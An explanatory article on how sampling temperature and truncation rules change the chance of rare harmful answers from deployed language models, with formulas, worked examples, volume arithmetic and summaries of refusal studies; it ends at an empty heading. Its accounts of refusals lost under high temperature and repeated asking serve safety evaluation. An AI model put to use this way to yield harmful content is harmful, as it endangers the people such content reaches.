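# Sampling temperature and rare harmful outputs in deployed language models

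## Sampling, harmful outputs and deployment volume

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of writing how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT pick the continuation partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the output departs from the most likely wording. Answers hardly vary at a low temperature, but raising it makes them vary more and makes very unlikely wordings more common, including harmful ones that developers trained the model to avoid.

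Harmful answers can be so rare that a tester who reads several thousand outputs never sees one. But a large provider handles billions of messages a day, and at that volume a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing occurs thousands of times a day. The temperature chosen for a deployed model affects, within limits, how often this happens.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the model turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answer ends when the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

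The softmax function does the conversion: raise the number e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to one. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives the standard formula for the probability that the next token is v:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before this step:

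$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens it. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
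| B | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| C | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The tokens keep the same probability ranking at every temperature. As T approaches zero, token A takes all the probability. This limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, $\arg\max_v z_v$. Because division by zero is undefined, software generally treats T = 0 as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the answer can still depend on the software. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) cites a comparison of five inference frameworks, the programs that run a model, in which the choice of framework changed benchmark scores even under greedy decoding.

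Most services also use truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Grover traces the reason to work by Holtzman and colleagues: sampling from the full distribution can produce degenerate text even at T = 1, because now and then the draw lands on one of the many tokens with a very low probability. Truncation keeps a set of tokens V′, gives every other token a probability of zero, and divides the probabilities of the survivors by their sum:

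$$\hat{P}(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in V'} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in V'$$

The common rules differ in how they choose the set. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes top-k and top-p, and *Control the Temperature* (2025) adds min-p.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most likely tokens | $V' = \{v : \text{rank}(v) \le k\}$ |
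| Top-p | The smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold ρ | smallest $V'$ with $\sum_{v \in V'} P(v) \ge \rho$ |
| Min-p | Tokens at least a fraction μ as likely as the most likely token | $V' = \{v : P(v) \ge \mu \cdot \max_u P(u)\}$ |

The effect of top-p and min-p depends on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first. In the example, tokens A and B together hold 91% of the probability at T = 1, so top-p with a threshold of 0.9 removes C. If the software truncates first, C is removed whatever the temperature. If it first raises the temperature to 2, A and B hold only 81%, and C stays in with a probability of 18.6%. Two services with identical settings can therefore differ in whether they ever produce C. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, llama.cpp, a program for running models,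 truncates first by default. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature never changes their ranking.

Truncation rules out any harmful answer that needs a removed token at some point. It also makes every surviving answer somewhat more likely, because it redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among those that remain. Whether the total chance of a harmful answer falls depends on which of these two kinds the model tends to give.

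### What counts as a harmful output

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the query and the tokens already drawn. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write it for a query c and an answer x of length L as

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

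A model is extremely unlikely to produce any one specific text of ordinary length. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the exact sequence has a probability of about 10⁻²³. It is more useful to estimate the combined probability of the many possible harmful answers, which requires a way to decide which answers are harmful.

A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether an output is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Liu and colleagues likewise define a harmful output as one that scores above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold gives a lower probability of harm for the same model, so a reported rate means little unless the judge and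 threshold are also reported.

Once the judge is fixed, each query has a query-level risk, the probability that one sampled answer to it is harmful at a given setting. With h(x; c) equal to 1 when the judge finds answer x to query c harmful, and 0 otherwise, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers:

$$Q_T(c) = \sum_{x\,:\,h(x;c)=1} p_T(x \mid c)$$

The subscript T is there because the risk belongs to a model at a particular temperature, and a higher temperature can multiply a small risk many times over. The tail rate is the average of this risk over the queries that a deployed model receives. If D(c) is the share of traffic that consists of query c, then

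$$r_T = \sum_{c} D(c)\, Q_T(c)$$

Very different situations can produce the same tail rate. If one query in 10,000 carries a risk of one in a hundred and the rest carry none, the tail rate is one in a million. It is also one in a million if every query carries a risk of one in a million. A provider could remove the whole problem in the first case by catching a small class of queries, but not in the second, where the risk is spread evenly across all queries.

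### Two sources of chance

When a deployed model answers a query, both the query it receives and the answer it samples are random. Most safety tests vary only the query. Angell and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations assembled diverse prompts or searched for adversarial ones, then sampled one or a few answers to each.

Their own experiment used a fixed set of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse. It used no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a refusal. For each request, five safety-trained models each gave one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1.

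| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling could also change which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

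Temperature alone does not explain the jump between the columns, because the number of draws also rises from one to 10,000. The 74% figure does not mean that the model usually complies, since a query-level risk of only about 10⁻⁴ would be expected to produce one harmful answer in 10,000 draws. Judge errors also accumulate. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only harmless answers would still show at least one "harmful" answer. Every request in the set asks for something harmful, so the figures describe query-level risks and do not give a tail rate for ordinary traffic. The experiment shows that sampling one answer per query reveals very little about the model's rarer answers.

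Ordinary quality tests are no better at exposing rare harmful outputs. Grover gave three models 240 arithmetic problems, under greedy decoding and at temperatures up to 1. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy was 30.4% with greedy decoding and 30.3% at T = 1, so a developer could reasonably conclude that temperature doesn't affect accuracy on that task. But with four runs per problem, the figure at T = 1 is based on 960 answers, which would almost certainly not include an output with a probability of one in a million.

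### The arithmetic of volume

If a model gives n answers and each has a probability p of being harmful, the expected number of harmful answers is n × p. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For n queries that each carry a risk p, the expected number of harmful outputs (n × p) and the probability of at least one are nearly equal when n × p is far below 1, but they diverge as it grows. Angell and colleagues treat the two as equal in a footnote about a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk. The expected number in that case is one a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three.

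OpenAI (2025) reported in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At a tail rate of one in a million, that volume would produce more than 2,500 harmful answers a day. That rate is an illustration, not a measurement of ChatGPT. The table applies the same volume to smaller rates.

| Tail rate | Expected per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
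|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 | 92% | practically certain |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 | 22% | practically certain |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 60% |

The volume has almost certainly grown since. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT rockets to 700M weekly users ahead of GPT-5 launch* put it above 3 billion messages a day by August 2025. OpenAI's later figures count users rather than messages, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion a week. For mid-2025, UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports 2.5 billion messages a day and some 700 million weekly users, or about 3.6 messages a day per user. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. That may be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*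 (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Doubling the volume doubles the expected count of harmful outputs, which is a small change when the tail rate is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

The expected count of harmful answers is still correct if they come in clusters, for example when a prompt that defeats a model's training spreads online. The formula for the probability of at least one harmful answer fails in that case, because it assumes that messages are independent. For the same average, clustering produces more days with few or no harmful answers and more days with very many.

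If a chatbot insults users, or flatters them into keeping a mistaken belief, half as many such answers do roughly half as much damage, so the expected count is the right measure. For harms so severe that one occurrence is too many, such as working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the chance of at least one is the better measure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, halving a tail rate of 10⁻⁸ cuts the expected cases from 25 a day to 12.5, but the chance of at least one that day stays above 99.99%. Keeping the chance of any case in a year below 1% at that volume would require a tail rate under about 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too low for a tester to confirm by counting answers.

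The average over all traffic can also understate the risk of the gravest harms, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep asking. If a query has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, however rarely other users send it. Limiting repeated requests lowers that chance without changing the model.

### Agents and the number of draws

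A count of messages understates the number of draws when the model works as an agent, because it carries out a task over many steps and samples its output at each one as it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. If each step has a probability s of being harmful and a task takes m steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − s)^m, or roughly m × s when that product is small. At one in a million per step, a 200-step task has about a one in 5,000 chance of including a harmful step. A million such tasks a day, each started by one user request, would produce about 200 harmful steps.

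OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* states that agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens across the company. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Both figures come from a company that builds agents, so they are weak evidence of how much the typical customer uses them.

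Steps within a task are also far from independent. Each step continues from text the agent has already produced, so one bad step can make the next more likely, or the agent may notice the mistake and undo it. Multiplying still gives the expected number of harmful steps, provided s is the average risk per step, but it overstates the number of affected tasks when several harmful steps occur in a row. A judge that scores one step at a time would also miss harm that comes only from a combination of steps. For example, an agent can leak a customer's records by copying a file, changing a permission and sending a message, each of which is harmless alone.

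## How temperature changes rare outputs and variety: the calculation

This section calculates how much a change in temperature changes the probability of a rare harmful answer and the variety of outputs. The formulas are exact for a single token draw. The worked examples use logits chosen for illustration, so their figures are not measurements of any model.

### The odds between two tokens

Dividing the softmax formula for token a by the formula for token b cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

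$$\frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T} = \left(\frac{P_1(a)}{P_1(b)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The odds between two tokens at temperature T are their odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for the whole distribution, which is to raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. Someone who has a model's probabilities but not its logits can therefore calculate the effect of a new temperature.

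| Odds at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | T = 2 | Growth from 0.7 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.037 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 4.6-fold |
| 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0049 | 0.032 | 95-fold |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 9,000-fold |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 860,000-fold |

The rarer a token is, the more a given rise in temperature multiplies its odds relative to the top token. Its probability grows by a somewhat smaller factor, because the top token's probability falls.

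The power law holds between single tokens and needs a correction for groups. Suppose n equally likely harmful tokens have the same total probability at T = 1 as a single harmful token. At temperature T, the group is n^(1−1/T) times as likely as the single token. A group of 1,000 is 4.9 times as likely at T = 1.3 and 32 times as likely at T = 2, but only about one nineteenth as likely at T = 0.7. A tester who knows only the total harmful probability at T = 1 cannot convert it to another temperature without knowing how many tokens share it.

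### When a higher temperature makes harm more likely

Let A be the set of tokens that lead to a harmful answer. The probability of drawing one of them is the sum of $e^{z/T}$ over A, divided by the same sum over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of the logarithm of such a sum with respect to T is minus the mean logit of the tokens in it, weighted by their probabilities, divided by T². Subtracting the derivative for the whole vocabulary from the derivative for A gives

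$$\frac{d \ln p_T(A)}{dT} = \frac{E[z] - E[z \mid A]}{T^2}$$

where E[z] is the mean logit over all draws and E[z | A] is the mean logit over the draws that land in A. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula for a single token.

Raising the temperature therefore makes a harmful set more likely only if the set's mean logit is below the overall mean. Most rare harmful tokens easily meet this condition because the overall mean stays close to the logits of the few tokens the model usually picks. The most likely token never meets it, because no mean can exceed the highest logit. Unless all the logits are equal, raising the temperature makes that token less likely and lowering it makes the token more likely.

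The overall mean logit also falls as the temperature rises, because tokens with low logits are sampled more often. The probability of a middle-ranked token can therefore rise at first and then fall as the temperature increases.

### Entropy and the price of variety

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_v P_T(v) \ln P_T(v)$$

Its exponential is the effective number of options, so twelve equally likely tokens count as twelve options, and twelve tokens of which one takes nearly all the probability count as little more than one. Writing Z for the sum of $e^{z/T}$ over the vocabulary and substituting the softmax formula turns the definition into H = ln Z − E[z]/T. The derivative of ln Z is −E[z]/T², and the derivative of E[z] is −Var(z)/T², where Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the distribution at temperature T. The two terms that contain E[z] cancel, which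 leaves

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

*Jeva* (2026) gives this formula for attention weights, which language models also compute with softmax. Mattei and Loureiro prove an equivalent version with 1/T as the variable. A variance cannot be negative, so the entropy of a single draw never falls when the temperature rises.

A very rare token adds almost nothing to the variance. If its probability is one in a million and its logit is 14 below the mean, it contributes about 0.0002. Nearly all the variety added by raising the temperature comes from moderately likely tokens, even though the probabilities of rare tokens increase by the largest factors.

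Dividing the derivative for harm by the derivative for entropy gives the price of variety:

$$\frac{d \ln p_T(A)}{dH} = \frac{T\,(E[z] - E[z \mid A])}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

If a small rise in temperature increases the effective number of options by 0.1% and the harmful probability by about 1%, the ratio of the second increase to the first is about 10. This ratio is high when the harmful tokens have far lower logits than the usual ones, and when the usual tokens' logits are so close together that raising the temperature does little to even out their probabilities.

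### A choice among twelve openings

Suppose a model chooses the first token of its answer from twelve candidates. One safe opening has a logit of 0, ten other safe ones have a logit of −2 each, and one that leads to a harmful answer has a logit of −14.

| T | Harmful probability | About one in | Effective options | Price of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 760 million | 4.5 | 10 |
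| 1.0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 million | 7.4 | 13 |
| 1.3 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 150,000 | 9.0 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,100 | 10.3 | 35 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 doubles the effective number of options and makes the harmful opening about 5,000 times as likely. If 2.5 billion answers a day began with this choice, the expected number of harmful ones would rise from about three to about 17,000 a day.

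The same increase in temperature has a much larger effect at low temperatures because of the T² in the denominator. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 multiplies the harmful probability by 10.5, going from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by 3.2, and going from 2.0 to 2.1 multiplies it by 1.3. But each gain in variety comes with a larger increase in harmful probability as temperature rises, because at high temperatures the safe openings are already nearly as evenly spread as they can be. Between 1.3 and 2.0, the harmful probability grows 29-fold while the number of options grows by 14%.

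The 5,000-fold figure depends heavily on the assumed gap of 14 between the top logit and the harmful one. The same doubling of options would make the harmful opening about 365 times as likely if the gap were 10, and about 270,000 times as likely if it were 20. A developer who knows the harmful opening in advance can read the gap from the logits, but developers usually don't know it.

Sampling software may also draw tokens this rare at the wrong frequency. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, its default method of drawing a token in 32-bit arithmetic is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷, and a more precise mode lowers that limit to about 10⁻¹⁴. The calculated probability at T = 0.7, 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, is below the default limit, so the frequency in production could differ from it even if the logits were known exactly.

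### Where cooling stops helping

If the opening with a logit of 0 is instead harmful and the other eleven are safe, the harmful probability is 21% at T = 2, 42% at T = 1 and 64% at T = 0.7, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature makes harmful answers more frequent here, even though most answers at T = 1 are safe, because the harmful opening is the most likely single token.

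Traffic contains queries of both kinds. Suppose that one query in a million has a harmful top opening, as in the swapped example, and all the others follow the original one. The tail rate is then

| T | Tail rate |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.7 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.85 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.0 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.3 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.85 cuts the rate of harmful outputs by more than nine tenths. Below about 0.85 the rate rises again, because queries whose most likely opening is harmful then account for most of the total. In the limit of zero temperature, the rate equals the share of traffic whose greedy answer is harmful. The experiment by Angell and colleagues showed that this share need not be small for dangerous requests. The temperature that minimizes the rate depends on the mix of queries, so 0.85 is specific to this example.

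### From one token to a whole answer

Temperature acts at every step of an answer. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the derivative of its logarithm is a sum over them:

$$\frac{d \ln p_T(x \mid c)}{dT} = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \left( E_t[z] - z_{x_t} \right)$$

Here $E_t[z]$ is the mean logit at step t and $z_{x_t}$ is the logit of the token drawn at that step. The query-level risk covers many harmful answers, so the right-hand side becomes an average over those answers, weighted by their probabilities. The risk rises with temperature if, on this average, the logits of the tokens in a harmful answer sum to less than the mean logits at the same steps.

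In the simplest case, an early step determines whether the model refuses or complies, and once it has begun to comply, every continuation is harmful. The later steps then contribute nothing to the sum, because $E_t[z] - z_{x_t}$ averages to zero over all possible continuations. The twelve-opening example therefore applies without change, however long the answer is.

Other harmful answers need several unlikely tokens in a row. If three steps each require a token with odds of 10⁻³ relative to the usual one, the combined odds are 10⁻⁹, and temperature changes them as it would change the odds of a single token at 10⁻⁹. Raising T from 0.7 to 1.3 multiplies the odds by 95 at each step and by about 860,000 for the three together.

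The match is looser when each step is only mildly unlikely. Suppose the harmful answer needs the less likely token in each of seven two-way choices with logits of 0 and −2. The gaps add up to 14, and the path has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 makes the path about 3,900 times as likely, compared with about 10,200 times for one two-way choice with a gap of 14. The difference comes from the denominator that makes the probabilities add up to one, which grows noticeably with temperature at each of the seven steps but hardly changes for the single choice.

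A long answer can also turn harmful at any point. If each of its L tokens has a chance h of starting a harmful passage, the risk per answer is 1 − (1 − h)^L, the same formula as for an agent's steps. For a 500-token answer, with h set to the harmful probability from the twelve-opening example, that risk is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 0.7, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at T = 1, 0.33% at T = 1.3 and 9.3% at T = 2. At the three lower temperatures, the risk per answer is about 500 times the risk per token, so it still grows about 5,000-fold between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3.

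That formula assumes that a harmful passage cannot be undone. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption by defining every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful too. A judge that reads the full answer may be more lenient if the model corrects itself. The formula also treats h as constant, although a model is nearly certain of the next token at many steps, and one odd token can make further odd tokens more likely.

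### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

It would be natural to expect the power law to hold for whole answers as well, so that an answer's probability at temperature T is its probability at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T and rescaled. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. The rescaling happens at every step, and its size depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof, which compares the two distributions:

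$$p_T^{\text{token}}(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t N_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})} \qquad\qquad p_T^{\text{sequence}}(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{N}$$

Each $N_t$ is the sum of the next-token probabilities given the preceding tokens, with each probability raised to the power 1/T. N is a single sum over all possible answers. The two distributions are the same only if the product of the $N_t$ is the same for every answer.

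A two-token example shows how token-by-token sampling differs from tempering the whole sequence. Opening *a* has a probability of 45% and only one possible continuation. Opening *b* has a probability of 55% and two equally likely continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 27.5%. At T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to 1, token-by-token sampling weights *a* by 0.45² and *b* by 0.55², so it picks *b* 60% of the time. Tempering the whole sequence weights *a* by 0.45² and *b* by 0.275² + 0.275², so it picks *a* 57% of the time.

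For safety, the relevant choice is often between a refusal with a few stock wordings and a harmful answer that the model could write in very many ways. Suppose the refusal has one wording and the harmful answer has 1,000 equally likely ones. Token-by-token temperature changes the odds of the harmful opening regardless of what follows. Sequence-level tempering would multiply those odds by a further 1000^(1−1/T), which is about 4.9 at T = 1.3 and about 1/19 at T = 0.7. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the general version for cooling, where the extra factor depends on the difference in Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy, between the continuations of the two openings. The same algebra holds for heating, with the direction reversed.

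Ordinary software applies temperature token by token because the sequence-level version involves N, a sum over an astronomical number of possible texts. Karan and Du approximate sequence-level cooling by repeatedly regenerating part of an answer and accepting or rejecting the change, which takes much more computation than generating a normal answer. A risk estimate calculated for the sequence-level distribution therefore does not carry over to a deployed model at the same temperature setting.

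The formula for entropy does not carry over to whole answers either. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin flip, and after a 0 it is almost certainly 0. When the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the entropy of the two-token text falls, and the effective number of texts drops from about 2.94 to 2.87. This happens because the model picks 0 more often as its first token at the higher temperature, and hardly any variety follows a 0. The drop is small and the model is artificial, but it shows that raising the temperature does not always make whole answers more varied. If a higher temperature makes a rare harmful path more likely while reducing the variety of whole answers, it adds harm with no gain in variety, and the trade-off calculated for a single token does not show this.

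### How truncation changes a rare path

A vocabulary of twelve tokens leaves out most of the tokens a real model can draw. *Top-nσ* (2024) describes the vast majority of tokens as a "noisy region", whose logits lie below those of the informative tokens and roughly follow a bell curve. We can imitate this region by adding 100,000 junk tokens, each with a logit of −20, to the twelve openings. Together, the junk tokens make up 0.009% of draws at T = 1, 0.66% at T = 1.3 and 49% at T = 2.

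If every step looked like this, a 500-token answer at T = 1.3 would contain about three junk tokens, enough to derail many answers. In practice, the chance of a junk token varies between steps and between models. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* reports that six of thirteen models scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower on a multiple-choice test at T = 1.3 than at T = 0.7, mostly because their output ran to the length limit or never stated an answer.

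Junk tokens also limit how much a higher temperature can raise the probability of the harmful opening. In the enlarged example, that probability peaks at about one in 9,500 near T = 2.2, where the overall mean logit has fallen to −14, the same as the harmful opening's logit. Raising the temperature further mainly adds gibberish.

Truncation can remove the harmful opening along with the junk. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature applied first, the eleven safe openings hold more than 90% of the probability up to about T = 1.6, so the harmful one has a probability of exactly zero. Above that temperature, the junk takes up enough probability that the safe openings fall below 90%, and top-p then keeps the harmful opening along with tens of thousands of junk tokens. The harmful opening's probability jumps from zero at T = 1.6 to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ at T = 1.7, so a tester who checked only the lower setting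 would never have seen it.

The same growth occurs in real models. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens each rule kept at every step while ten models wrote long texts. Temperature was applied before each rule, as it is by default in the widely used programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang.

| Rule | Median tokens kept, T = 1 | Median tokens kept, T = 2 |
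|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-k 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing all logits by T scales the distances and the standard deviation equally, so temperature doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps. In the twelve-opening example, min-p at 0.1 excludes the harmful token until the temperature passes 6. The median number of tokens kept can hide the steps that matter. At T = 1, top-p keeps a median of two tokens but a mean of 73, because it keeps many low-ranked tokens whenever probability is spread over many tokens.

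Software that truncates first avoids the growth, so in the enlarged example top-p at 0.9 would exclude the harmful opening at every temperature.

A path of mildly unlikely tokens is much harder to block by truncation. In the path of seven two-way choices, the less likely token has 12% of the probability at T = 1, so both top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 keep it at every step. The whole path is still about as rare as the single harmful opening that these rules remove. If temperature comes first, cooling to 0.7 reduces the less likely token to 5%, so both rules remove it and block the path. If truncation comes first, both rules keep the token, and cooling only makes the path rarer. Truncating first therefore protects a hot model from very rare tokens but gives up some of the protection that truncation adds to a cool one.

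Truncation can also raise the probability of a harmful output that it doesn't remove. In the enlarged example, top-k with k = 50 keeps the harmful opening but removes nearly all the junk, which raises the harmful probability at T = 2 from 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Top-p increases a token's probability by at most a factor of 1/ρ per step, or 1.11 at a threshold of 0.9, but these increases can multiply over every token in an answer.

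The increase can be much larger when there are many safe alternatives, each unlikely. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 30%, and 70 different refusals have 1% each. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 3%, which removes all the refusals. A model that would have refused 70% of the time then always gives the harmful answer.

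## What has been measured: temperature, refusals and harmful answers

Researchers measure the effect of temperature by giving models the same prompts at several settings and counting how often they refuse, comply or produce nonsense. These rates usually shift by a few percentage points. For answers too rare to count, one group has computed guaranteed lower bounds on the probability, which change by many orders of magnitude with temperature.

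### Refusals at high temperatures

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350. Each model responded to every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of three temperatures, with responses limited to 128 tokens each. Three classifiers labeled the responses by majority vote, and a separate detector identified gibberish.

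Howard and colleagues took the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding and measured what share of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. At T = 2 the average was 91.9%, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and benchmarks. But a user can ask more than once, so the table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was coherent and not a refusal.

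| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate at T = 1, and its rate grew by the largest factor, about five. This fits the rule that rarer outcomes grow by larger factors, but Llama also used a different truncation rule from the other models.

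The lost refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried that risk, about 47% of prompts would produce at least one such response in ten samples, but only 25% of all its refused prompts did. Some prompts must therefore carry a much higher risk than 6.2%, and many others a risk too small for ten samples to reveal.

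The 91.9% figure counts gibberish as a lost refusal, and some of the refused prompts were harmless ones that the model should have answered, so a lost refusal is not necessarily a harmful answer. Because the figure starts from greedy refusals, the count of refusals can only go down, although sampling also turns some greedy answers into refusals. The refusal rate on all the prompts that a model should refuse is a fairer measure of the net effect. On the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the largest of the three benchmarks, that rate was 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points lower at T = 2 than under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop, from 88.3% to 78.7%, but up to 7.2% of its output there was gibberish. On JailbreakBench, another of the three, Gemma-4-12B's rate stayed at 95.0%.

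The classifiers may also introduce an error in the other direction by overcounting the refusals that remain. When three of the researchers labeled 50 answers by hand, the classifiers matched the human majority on 45. The classifiers labeled the other five as refusals, and most of the humans did not.

Howard and colleagues kept truncation on throughout. Six models used the settings their developers ship or recommend, which keep at most 20 or 64 tokens per step. Llama-3.1-8B ships with only top-p, set to 0.9, and in a pilot the detector flagged 70.5% of its answers as gibberish at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. Top-p is expected to fail this way at high temperatures, as in the example with 100,000 junk tokens. The team switched Llama to p-less sampling, a truncation rule with no threshold to set. Because of truncation, the results exclude any harmful answer that needs a token below the cutoff,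 and rates could differ on a service with weaker truncation.

Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples on these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. They call this a low risk, but it amounts to 7,200 to 14,000 harmful answers per million. The prompts come from safety benchmarks, so the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic. Classifiers that wrongly flagged one in 100 harmless answers would also produce a figure of about this size, even if no answers were harmful. Howard and colleagues give the figure only for T = 2, so it is unclear how much of it is due to the high temperature.

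### How a refusal gets lost

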